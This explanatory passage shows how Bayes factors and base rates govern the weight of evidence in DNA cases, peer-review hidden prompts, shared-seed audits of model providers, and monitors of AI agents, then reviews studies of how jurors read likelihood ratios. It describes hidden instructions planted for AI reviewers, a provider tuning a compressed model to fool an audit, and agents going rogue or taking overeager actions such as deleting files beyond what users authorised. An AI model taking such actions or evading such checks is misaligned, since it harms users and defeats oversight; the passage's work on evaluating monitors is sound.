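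These errors have sent people to prison. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, although 11 witnesses placed him in another state. The DNA test against him gave a false positive. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the attacker's, and it mistook the mixture for one person's profile, which appeared to match Durham's. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

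Even so, many American courts insisted on a figure for m before they would admit a DNA match, while none had rejected a match for lack of data on e. The estimate of m comes from population statistics, but e depends on how people handle samples and is much harder to measure. Similarly, ICML's organisers could calculate the probability of a coincidence from the size of their dictionary, but that calculation does not measure how often an innocent reviewer picks up the phrases in another way.

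### Losing the guarantee

The calculation also fails if the organisers do not draw new phrases for each paper. According to The Transmitter, the telltale phrases at NeurIPS included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed.

If those four prompts asked for the same phrases, they no longer protected against matches caused by a reviewer's writing habits. The probability of an innocent match would depend on how often people use such phrases, and a reviewer who used them habitually could match on paper after paper. Drawing new phrases from a large dictionary for each paper would reduce this problem, even if the phrases were ordinary, because a reviewer's favourite phrases would seldom be drawn.

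Hidden instructions can also lead to accusations against the wrong people. Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt to manipulate reviewers. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading an online discussion about them. The prompt had looked like strong evidence against the authors only because he had not considered that the organisers might have planted it.

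### Recording the agent's random seed

An operator can also take most of the chance out of an agent's log by making its random choices reproducible. Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if the purchasing agent's operator records the seed, an auditor can recompute every tie-break and see whether supplier X should have won it.

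Suppose the auditor's results match all 20 ties in the original log, including X's five wins. An agent that followed its claimed policy was certain to produce this log from this seed. An agent that picked X in 25% of ties, using other random numbers, would produce the same 20 outcomes with probability 0.25⁵ × 0.75¹⁵, or about 1 in 77,000. Checking the log against the seed therefore changes the Bayes factor from 90 in favour of this kind of deviation to about 77,000 against it.

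But the operator might have picked a seed that favours X. Under the claimed policy, about 0.26% of seeds give X at least 5 wins in 20, so an operator who kept trying seeds would find one in fewer than 400 attempts on average and would then pass every later check.

*CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) addresses this problem for networks of computers. In an earlier system, PeerReview, each computer kept a tamper-evident log, and others could replay the log through a reference program to look for faults. The comparison failed when a computer made random choices, because the replay would make different ones. Publishing the random seed would fix that, but would also let everyone predict the computer's future choices and would expose any secret keys it had generated at random. If each computer's operator chose a new seed after every audit, a dishonest operator could pick seeds that produced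 favorable results.

Backes and colleagues therefore set four requirements:

- The numbers must be as good as truly random ones for cryptographic purposes.
- The computer must be able to prove that it derived each number correctly from the seed.
- Someone who has seen the past numbers and proofs must still be unable to predict the next number.
- No computer may influence its own numbers through the choice of seed.

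In their solution, the seed comes from a joint coin toss that no single participant controls. Each computer has a mathematical function that anyone can run forwards but only that computer can run backwards. Starting from the seed, the computer runs the function backwards one step at a time and scrambles the result of each step into a random number. An auditor who receives the latest result can run the function forwards to check that it leads back to the seed, but cannot work out the next result.

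Backes and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version has a weakness, because a computer can work out its own future numbers. The purchasing agent's operator could not change who wins the next tie, but could find out that X will win it and save a large order for that tie. Removing this weakness takes more computation.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a shared seed to language models. Its method, Token-DiFR, tests whether a provider ran the model it claims to run. The shared seed lets an auditor predict almost every token, whereas an auditor without it can only compare patterns across many answers.

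At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score. A common way to make the choice random is to add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model over the provider's whole text in one pass. The auditor then uses the seed to reproduce the same random numbers and adds them to the copy's scores to find which token should have been picked at each position.

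The divergence of the provider's token is the winner's total minus the token's own total, so it is zero when the token is the winner. If "cheap" should have won with a total of 9.2, but the provider's text has "low", with a total of 9.1, the divergence is 0.1. The auditor limits the effect of extreme values, averages the divergences over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs. At each position, the auditor gives the trusted copy the provider's actual preceding text, so one mismatch does not invalidate later comparisons.

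Some mismatches occur even when the provider is honest. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the model Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers. In their own experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched between an honest provider and the auditor.

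One mismatched token is weak evidence of deviation. A match is also weak evidence of compliance, because a slightly altered model still picks the expected token more than 95% of the time. The auditor therefore has to combine many small differences. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough to separate a copy compressed to 4-bit precision from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC score of 0.9993 out of 1. A small increase in temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, was much harder to detect. Even with 10,000 tokens, a simple average gave an AUC of only 0.77.

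A shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without one, an auditor might measure how improbable the provider's text is under the genuine model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its text was, on average, as probable as honest text. The test then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still detected the compression.

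### Why an AUC of 0.999 is not a 99.9% probability of deviation

AUC, or "area under the curve", refers to a curve that plots a test's detection rate against its false positive rate as the auditor lowers the threshold for flagging a sample. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen sample from an altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen honest sample. With an AUC of 0.9993, the altered sample would score higher in 9,993 out of 10,000 such pairs.

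The AUC is computed over pairs of one altered sample and one honest one, so it does not depend on how common deviation is. An adjudicator has a score from one provider and does not know whether that provider deviated. Suppose the threshold catches 98% of altered models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 100 of 10,000 providers deviate. The test flags 98 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 honest providers, so a flagged provider has about a 50% probability of having deviated.

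The AUC also covers thresholds that no adjudicator would use, including some that flag half of all honest providers, so Karvonen and colleagues report a second version that counts only false positive rates below 1%. For 4-bit compression and 300 tokens, the full AUC is 0.9993 and the restricted version is 0.9768.

Even when the AUC is high, the highest scores may not be the most incriminating. If 1 honest sample in 1,000 scores above every altered sample and the other 999 score below every altered sample, the AUC is 0.999, but the highest scores all come from honest providers.

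Unusual but harmless settings could cause such scores. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each service to choose the top-scoring token every time, which removes the need for a shared seed. Three services diverged noticeably from the reference copy. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older conversation format and an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

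Checking more text would not remove this kind of error, because the same setting affects every answer. If 1 honest provider in 100 has a harmless difference that triggers a flag, the Bayes factor for a flag cannot exceed 100, even after a million tokens. A provider can raise that limit by publishing its conversation format and system prompt, so the auditor can run the trusted copy the same way.

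## Alarms from agent monitors and AI-text detectors

An accuser is more likely to have an alarm from a monitor than a recorded random seed or anything like the hidden phrases in peer review. A monitor is a program that reads what an agent does and flags anything that looks wrong. Many monitors are language models themselves. Teachers and editors similarly use AI-text detectors to flag writing that may have come from a machine.

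As with an audit flag, the Bayes factor of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. The adjudicator, however, wants to know the alarm's precision, which is the posterior probability that a flagged case is bad. Precision also depends on how common bad cases are among everything the monitor checks. Precision measured on a test set therefore holds only for that set's share of bad cases, which the developer usually chose.

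### Two intrusions among 100,000 events

This problem arose in computer security long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

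Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 innocent events. The Bayes factor is 100,000, yet only about 66% of alarms are right, because there are two true alarms and one false one on an average day. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. If it catches them all but raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 innocent events, the share falls to 2%, because there are then 100 false alarms a day for the same two true ones.

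Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits a detector's usefulness. Several detectors tested at the time had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the network he considered could tolerate.

When the detector raises no alarm in this example, it is almost always right. This doesn't show that the detector works well, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.998% of the time simply because that share of events is innocent.

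### Precision on a test set and in use

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on records of coding agents, some of which went "rogue" by, for example, stealing data or destroying a database. The best monitor, which used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step, flagged 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones, so its alarm has a Bayes factor of about 17.

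Half of the 216 runs in this test were rogue, and with that mix 94% of alarms are right (the precision). In a larger collection that the researchers built to be more realistic, 8.1% of runs were rogue. That gives prior odds of 0.088, posterior odds of 1.5, and a precision of 60%, which is the figure they report. If only 1 run in 1,000 were rogue, precision would be 1.7%.

The 60% precision is uncertain. The false positive rate comes from 108 clean runs, about six of which set off the monitor, which is compatible with a true rate from 2.6% to 11.6%. Precision at the 8.1% base rate could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 77%. The 8.1% was also a design choice, not a measurement of how often deployed agents go rogue. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions, likewise assumes a base rate of 8%. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that look for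 faulty citations, considers a base rate of 1% to 5% realistic, and at 2% only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are right.

An alarm from a monitor with a high detection rate can still be weak evidence that a run is rogue. In the *StepShield* test, a monitor with 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the rogue runs but also 78% of the clean ones. An alarm from this monitor therefore has a Bayes factor of 1.1, and raises the probability that a run is rogue from 8.1% to only 8.9%.

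The opposite problem arises when bad cases dominate the test set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reported precision of about 0.97 to 0.99 for monitors that check whether an agent quietly left a task unfinished. But 144 of the 165 runs (87%) had failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have had a precision of 0.87.

Naagarajan and Streif point this out and do the conversion. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, their combined monitor catches 63% of failures, so an alarm has a Bayes factor of 6.3 for failure. Precision is 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. Even a correct alarm would not show that the agent deviated from its claimed policy, because an agent can follow that policy and still fail at the task.

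Test sets in this field normally contain a large share of attacks or anomalies. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. In test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. No evaluation varied that share to measure the effect on precision.

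### The Claude Code action classifier

Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor in everyday use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user before it runs a command. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead whether to block the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way.

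The detection rate is therefore 83%, and the Bayes factor is 0.83 ÷ 0.004, or about 207. If 1 action in 10,000 is overeager, a million actions include 100 overeager ones, and the classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 acceptable actions, so only about 2% of blocked actions are overeager.

The table applies the Bayes factors of three monitors to different base rates. The Claude Code column is for single actions, and the other two are for whole runs.

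| Share of cases that are bad | Monitor of unfinished tasks (factor 6.3) | Monitor of rogue runs (factor 17) | Claude Code classifier (factor 207) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 86% | 94% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 15% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 2% |

The sample has only 52 actions because, as Anthropic explains, each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. About nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate from 9% to 30%. That range matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust auto mode with important systems, but it hardly changes how likely an alarm is to be correct, because precision stays between 1.7% and 2.2%. Uncertainty about the false positive rate affects precision more, even though that rate comes from a much larger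 sample. Forty wrongly blocked actions in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.29% to 0.54%, which puts precision between 1.5% and 2.7%.

The way the 52 actions were selected may matter more than their small number. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might also be more likely to miss those. If it caught half the share of overeager actions that the sample suggests, precision would fall to 1%.

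The factor of 207 also applies only to a particular blocked action. Suppose an accuser argues that some action in a 100-action session must have been overeager because the classifier raised at least one alarm. If false alarms are independent, at least one alarm occurs in 33% of sessions with no overeager actions and in 89% of sessions with one overeager action. The Bayes factor for this vaguer accusation is therefore only 2.7.

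### When the Bayes factor changes

Converting precision from one base rate to another assumes that the detection and false positive rates stay the same. If they do, *HALLMARK* is right that the ranking of detectors in a benchmark holds at any base rate, even though their precision changes. But both rates can change when a monitor is used on different cases.

Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector of hijacked agents that caught 77% of attacks. It also flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of the harmless runs that the benchmark included as hard cases. An alarm therefore has a Bayes factor of 6.5 when the alternative to an attack is an ordinary run, and 2.0 when it is a hard case. If 2% of runs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real attacks is 11.7% when the harmless runs are ordinary and 3.9% when they are hard cases. An agent whose legitimate work often looks suspicious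 will therefore set off more false alarms than the rate for ordinary runs suggests.

On a different benchmark, the same detector flagged 22.5% of hijacked runs and 22.4% of harmless ones, so an alarm there provided essentially no evidence of hijacking. A monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request did better. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, its alarm had a Bayes factor of 23 on one benchmark and 2.8 on the other. An accuser who relies on published error rates has to show that the agent's tools and tasks resemble those in the test.

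### What "98% AI-generated" means

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". The number might be the share of sentences that look machine-written, the essay's rank within some reference collection, or a model's internal score rescaled to look like a percentage, but most people would take it as the probability that the essay came from AI.

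Even if the score is a posterior probability, it depends on the prior built into the detector's calibration. Suppose the developer calibrated the detector on a collection in which half the texts were AI-generated. The prior odds are then even, and a score of 98% means posterior odds of 49 to 1, so the Bayes factor is 49. In a class where AI wrote 1 essay in 100, the same evidence gives a 33% probability that AI wrote the flagged essay.

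Schnell gives a similar example with a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of all essays are AI-generated, 16% of flagged essays are AI-generated, and this share rises to 95% if half of all essays are. To be certain that AI wrote an essay, one would have to show that no human could have written it, a very strong claim about ordinary prose.

The false positive rate also depends on who is writing. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. At that false positive rate, a flag would have a Bayes factor of only about 1.6 even if the detector caught all AI-written text.

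Other researchers built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found near-perfect accuracy and no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. Today's detectors may also be better than those of 2023. An instructor therefore needs the error rates of the detector they used, measured on students like the accused.

### Several alarms about one agent

An accuser can multiply the Bayes factors of several alarms only if the alarms are independent, both when the agent is innocent and when it is not. Otherwise, multiplying them repeats the mistake of squaring the risk of cot death in the Clark case.

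The seven text detectors show that false alarms can be far from independent. If their errors had been independent, at most about 3 of the 91 essays would have been wrongly flagged by all seven, but 18 were. Those essays had unusually predictable wording, a property that several early detectors relied on directly or indirectly. A second detector that relies on the same property will often repeat the first one's mistake.

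One agent's alarms can share a cause in the same way. By default, the Claude Code classifier treats only the code repository the agent is working in as trusted. Suppose a company stores its files elsewhere and has not added that location to the classifier's settings. An agent might then trigger an alarm every time it tries to upload a report there, even though its user asked it to.

If 1 upload in 10,000 is unauthorised and the classifier blocks three attempts at the same upload, treating the alarms as independent means cubing the single-alarm Bayes factor of 207. The result is a factor of about 9 million and a 99.9% probability that the upload was unauthorised. But if the next attempt has a 50% chance of triggering another alarm after a false one, and a 90% chance after a correct one, each repeat multiplies the factor by only 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. The three alarms together then have a factor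 of about 670, and the probability is 6%.

The factor for a second alarm has to come from cases that have already set off the first, as with the beards and mustaches in *Collins*. The Claude Code classifier, for example, works in two stages. A quick filter catches 93.4% of overeager actions and flags 8.5% of acceptable ones, a factor of 11. A slower check reconsiders only what the filter flagged, and the factor for the whole process is 207. The slower check contributes a factor of about 19, which already accounts for any errors the two stages share.

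Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained a language model to look for rule violations by a flight-booking agent and had to deal with repeated findings. In one set of experiments, three of the 20 rules accounted for 79% to 84% of the violations found. They gave the auditing model full credit the first time it exposed a violation of a given rule in a conversation, half credit the second time and none after that. These weights are a training choice and not probabilities, but they reflect the same idea, that another violation of the same rule adds much less than a violation of a new one.

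### When a weak alarm justifies a further look

Operators can reasonably reply that they use alarms to choose which actions to review, not as proof. If 2% of the actions that Claude Code blocks are overeager, a person who reviews all 4,083 blocked actions in the earlier example will find 83 overeager ones. They would need to review about 830,000 randomly chosen actions to find that many.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the burden of checking as well as on the probability that the action was bad. At 2%, a blocked action is worth checking if missing a bad one would be more than about 50 times as harmful as the burden of the check. Claude Code's immediate response to a block is even less of a burden. Anthropic says that a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a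 row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and prompts a person. A blameless agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average, so being stopped is weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself.

This defence assumes that someone checks the alarms. Axelsson cites studies of industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Claude Code users approved 93% of the permission requests that auto mode was designed to replace, and Anthropic says that people asked so often stop paying close attention. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using a monitor to rank runs for human review, with a threshold that produces no more alarms than the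 staff can handle.

The review also needs evidence that the monitor did not have. A reviewer who rereads the same log may make the same mistake, but they can ask the user whether the action was authorised. Suppose users say no for 95% of the blocked actions that were overeager and, through forgetfulness or misunderstanding, for 1% of those that were not. A "no" has a Bayes factor of 95 among blocked actions and raises the probability that the action was overeager from 2% to 66%. That would justify a full investigation, but an adjudicator who upheld every accusation at that probability would be wrong about a third of the time.

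## How people read a reported likelihood ratio

A Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, helps an adjudicator only if they multiply it by the prior odds. Psychologists have tested whether people do this with forensic evidence, usually by having mock jurors read a short case and an expert's conclusion. In a typical experiment, the expert reports that the findings are 100 times more likely if the defendant's shoe made a print than if another shoe did. Most participants change their beliefs far less than the ratio requires, and some change them in the wrong direction.

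### Measuring the weight a reader gives the ratio

Researchers can ask each participant for the odds of guilt before and after the expert's evidence. Dividing the second answer by the first gives the effective likelihood ratio:

effective likelihood ratio = posterior odds ÷ prior odds

This is the ratio that would have moved someone who followed Bayes' rule by the same amount.

Suppose an adjudicator thinks there is a 10% chance that the purchasing agent deviated, or prior odds of 1 to 9. An expert then reports the Bayes factor of 90. We can infer much about how the adjudicator read the report from the probability they give next.

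| Probability of deviation after the report | Posterior odds | Effective ratio | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.47 | Took the report as evidence of compliance |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 | Ignored the report |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 3 | Gave the report too little weight |
| 91% | 10 to 1 | 90 | Applied Bayes' rule |
| 98.9% | 90 to 1 | 810 | Committed the prosecutor's fallacy |

In the bottom row, the adjudicator treated the reported 90 as the posterior odds and left out the prior odds of 1 to 9. The effective ratio is therefore nine times the reported one. The fallacy is detectable only because the prior odds were not even. An adjudicator who started at 50% would answer 98.9% with or without the fallacy.

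*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers that tested how people respond to numerical likelihood ratios. It compared the results on three main criteria. Readers are sensitive if they give more weight to a higher ratio, orthodox if the ratio they effectively apply is close to the reported one, and coherent if they avoid logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy. Sensitivity is the easiest to satisfy. A reader who treats a ratio of 100 as 2 and a ratio of a million as 5 is sensitive but far from orthodox.

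### A ratio of a million treated as less than ten

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, gave 541 American adults a case in which a man had sexually assaulted a woman in her home. Someone had seen the defendant nearby, but the victim could not identify him and he had a plausible alibi. Participants first read that a laboratory had tested either DNA from a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on the floor, but the result was unclear. They gave a verdict and estimated the chances of guilt. They then answered again, this time supposing that the test had found a match.

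The expert described the match as a likelihood ratio, as the proportion of people or shoes that would match by chance, or in words. The ratio was either 100 or a million, and the other two formats had versions equivalent to each.

About half of the participants stated the odds of guilt in their own numbers. Their median effective ratio was 1.5, which would raise a 10% probability of guilt to 14%. The others ticked one of 17 levels between "impossible" and "certain", with most levels a factor of ten apart. This group responded as if the ratio was about 100 for the stronger evidence and about 10 for the weaker evidence.

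Thompson and Newman suspect that people find it easier to tick a very high number than to think of one. Morrison and colleagues are less sure that the list of levels measures understanding, because people may pick a position on the list without paying much attention to the figures. People might pick the same position if the top figure were a billion instead of ten million.

Nine of the reviewed papers measured orthodoxy. With one possible exception, the average effective ratio was weaker than the reported one. A reported ratio of a million often produced a median effective ratio below ten. Numbers, chance-match probabilities and verbal descriptions all had this problem, and none was consistently better.

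### Why 450 and 495,000 have similar effects

In Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, 494 people read about a larceny trial with evidence of low, moderate or high strength. The numerical likelihood ratios were 4.5, 450 and 495,000. Participants gave more weight to 450 than to 4.5, but gave 495,000 no more weight than 450, although it is 1,100 times as large.

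A later experiment with five ratios found a similar pattern. Average estimates were about the same for 5 and 55, rose at 550, and stayed near that higher level for 5,500 and 550,000.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that readers may sort ratios into two groups, low and high, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. Most earlier experiments compared only two ratios, usually one on each side of that boundary, which would explain why their participants seemed sensitive to the size of the ratio. Morrison and colleagues recommend testing this hypothesis with at least two ratios on each side.

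If they are right, many adjudicators would react to the purchasing agent's factor of 90 much as they would to a factor of 5. They would also see little difference between the two factors for the hidden phrases in peer review, 8,000 and 61 million, even though that difference can determine whether a flagged reviewer probably broke the rule.

### Weak evidence of guilt read as evidence of innocence

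Some experts replace the number with words. The Association of Forensic Science Providers, a UK body, recommends "weak or limited" support for ratios from 1 to 10, "moderate" from 10 to 100, and stronger phrases above that. On this scale, the purchasing agent's ratio of 90 is moderate support. An alarm from the monitor of unfinished tasks, with a ratio of 6.3, is weak support for the claim that the agent failed at its task.

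Any likelihood ratio above 1 should raise the probability of guilt. Yet when Martire and colleagues described the evidence as weak support for guilt, participants tended to think the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. Perkins, in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, reports that more than half of the participants lowered their estimate. Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. It was strongest when the expert expressed the strength of the evidence in words, and in their second experiment, with 411 people, it appeared only for evidence of guilt.

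A follow-up experiment by Martire's group, which Morrison and colleagues also reviewed, compared formats:

| How the expert presented weak evidence of guilt | Participants who took it as evidence of innocence |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line | 38% |
| Words with the full verbal scale | 32% |
| A number | 13% |

Martire and colleagues think the effect may come from people's expectations. A juror who expects a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence may treat a weak result as a point for the defence, reasoning that a guilty person would have left clearer traces. But a correctly calculated ratio already allows for this, because its numerator is the probability of finding exactly this evidence if the defendant is guilty. If guilty people rarely left such faint traces, the ratio would be lower and might fall below 1.

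An adjudicator could make the same misreading in a case about an agent. A likelihood ratio of 6.3 raises a 10% probability of failure to 41%. An adjudicator who is told only that the alarm is "weak evidence" of failure might lower the 10% instead.

### How often readers commit the prosecutor's fallacy

Estimates of how common the fallacy is depend heavily on the task. Thompson and Newman showed participants several statements and asked which correctly interpreted the expert's evidence. Two of the statements wrongly turned the expert's figure into the probability that the DNA or shoeprint came from the defendant. Among participants given a likelihood ratio, 86% judged at least one of these two statements correct, compared with 78% of those given a chance-match probability and 26% of those given only words.

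Many participants may simply have recognised familiar wording. One false statement was that it was "100 times more likely" (or a million times) that the evidence came from the defendant than from a random person. Of those who had read a likelihood ratio, which sounds much the same, 91% accepted the statement, compared with 57% of those who had read a chance-match probability. On average, participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7.

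People who accepted the false statements tended to give harsher verdicts. Among those who made only this error, 32% convicted the defendant, compared with 15% of those who made no error and 3% of those who committed only the defence attorney's fallacy. The misreading may have caused some of the convictions, but people who already thought the defendant guilty may also have been more willing to accept a statement to that effect.

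The fallacy is much less common when people give their own probabilities. Morrison and colleagues describe an experiment by Nance and Morris in which 1 person in 25 would match by chance. Someone committing the fallacy would subtract that 4% from 100% and get a 96% probability of guilt. Only 2% of participants gave this answer after hearing the chance-match probability, and 8% after hearing the equivalent likelihood ratio of 25. These figures may overstate how many committed the fallacy, since 96% is also the correct answer for anyone who started with a 50% probability of guilt.

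The review concludes that the prosecutor's fallacy may be less widespread than people fear. Giving the evidence too little weight seems to be the more common error, as it was among the students in Thompson and Schumann's 1987 study.

### Explaining the ratio to the reader

Almost all of these experiments gave people a likelihood ratio without explaining it. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) tested whether an explanation would help. Participants watched a video of an expert testifying about whether a suspect was the speaker in a recording. The ratio was 30 or 3,000, and the rest of the case made the suspect seem either more or less likely to be the speaker. For some participants, the expert also explained what a likelihood ratio means and how to combine it with prior odds.

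The review's results below exclude answers from people whose prior odds were even, because those answers fit both Bayes' rule and the fallacy.

| | With the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Used the reported ratio correctly | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Only nine people in the top row used the ratio correctly. If the explanation had no effect, chance would put at least seven of the nine in the first column about 5.5% of the time. The difference in the second row is also small enough to be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding.

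Two flaws in the explanation might account for this. It used a ratio of 4 as its example, so participants had to work out for themselves how to apply the method to 30 or 3,000. Its first example also started from even prior odds, so it may have taught some viewers the fallacy it was meant to prevent. Morrison and colleagues still expect a better explanation to help, and recommend using the ratio from the case itself and uneven prior odds.

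### Tables that convert priors to posteriors

A table can list the posterior probabilities for a range of priors, so the reader doesn't have to calculate them. For a likelihood ratio of 25, it would show that a prior of 5% becomes 57%, a prior of 10% becomes 74%, and a prior of 50% becomes 96%.

Nance and Morris gave some participants a table of this kind. With a ratio of 25, the median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9.0 without the table and between 4.1 and 5.4 with it. A reader with the table who started at 10% would therefore end up between 31% and 38%, although the table showed 74%. In their second experiment the ratio was in the thousands, and the median effective ratio was 7.0 with or without the table.

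A third experiment, by Bayer and colleagues, looked more promising. Participants who saw the full verbal scale beside the number had a median effective ratio of the right order of magnitude, and so did those who also saw a graph for converting priors to posteriors. Because the verbal scale alone was enough, the experiment could not show whether the graph helped. Participants also gave their priors on an eight-level scale and their posteriors on a different five-level scale, and Morrison and colleagues could not work out how the effective ratios had been calculated from the two.

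They also criticise the tables for using probabilities. In a table of odds, a likelihood ratio of 25 multiplies the odds by 25 in every row, so 1 to 9 becomes 25 to 9 and 1 to 1 becomes 25 to 1. In a table of probabilities, the reader cannot easily see this multiplication, because the same ratio adds about 64 percentage points to a prior of 10% but only about 10 points to a prior of 90%. None of the 17 papers tested a table of odds.

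### Reporting error rates instead

In *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022) tried replacing the ratio with the expert's track record. Their 738 participants read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Some received one of five likelihood ratios, from 5 to 550,000. Others read that fingerprint examiners had been right 50%, 63%, 75%, 88% or 99% of the time in a test with 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs.

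Participants' estimates of how likely it was that the defendant left the print rose more steeply with accuracy than with the likelihood ratio. Their estimates of guilt rose with accuracy but did not clearly change with the ratio.

Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the five levels in the two formats are not equivalent. The weakest likelihood ratio was 5, which is real evidence, whereas an examiner with 50% accuracy does no better than a coin toss. If examiners make both kinds of error equally often, a declared match has a likelihood ratio of 1 at 50% accuracy, 1.7 at 63% and 99 at 99%. People can dismiss an examiner who is wrong half the time without knowing any statistics, which may partly explain the steeper rise.

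In a second experiment, 499 people received a ratio of 5.5 million, an accuracy figure, or both. Those who saw only the ratio put the probability that the print was the defendant's at 84% on average. Those who saw both the ratio and an accuracy figure of 63% gave an average of 66%, close to the 63% average among people who saw only that accuracy figure. Those who saw both were right to rely mainly on the accuracy figure, for the same reason that laboratory errors limit the strength of a DNA match.

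However, some participants may have just repeated a number they were given. People who had just read that examiners were 63% accurate gave an average answer of 63%. An accuracy of 63% gives a 63% probability only if the prior odds are even, so giving that answer in other cases also ignores the prior. Ribeiro and colleagues did not ask for estimates before the fingerprint evidence, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

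Morrison and colleagues object to mixing likelihood ratios with error rates. A system that calculates a likelihood ratio does not declare a match or a non-match, so a rate of wrong declarations does not describe its performance. This objection is weaker for an agent monitor that either raises an alarm or does not, because its error rates determine the Bayes factor.

### Judges and lawyers

Adjudicators are often professionals, and professionals also have trouble with likelihood ratios. Dutch criminal judges and defence lawyers who read fictitious forensic reports understood the ratios poorly, mainly because of the prosecutor's fallacy. Forensic professionals did much better but still made many mistakes. All three groups tended to overrate their understanding.

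Later Dutch studies had similar results. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals*, 269 detectives, crime scene investigators, prosecutors, lawyers and judges assessed fingerprint reports and got about a quarter of the comprehension questions wrong. *The Interpretation of Forensic Conclusions by Professionals and Students* (2023) compared these professionals with 96 students and found no significant difference. However, judges do not seem to dislike likelihood ratios. In *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges*, 39 Dutch judges appreciated a fictitious expert report about equally whether or not it used them.

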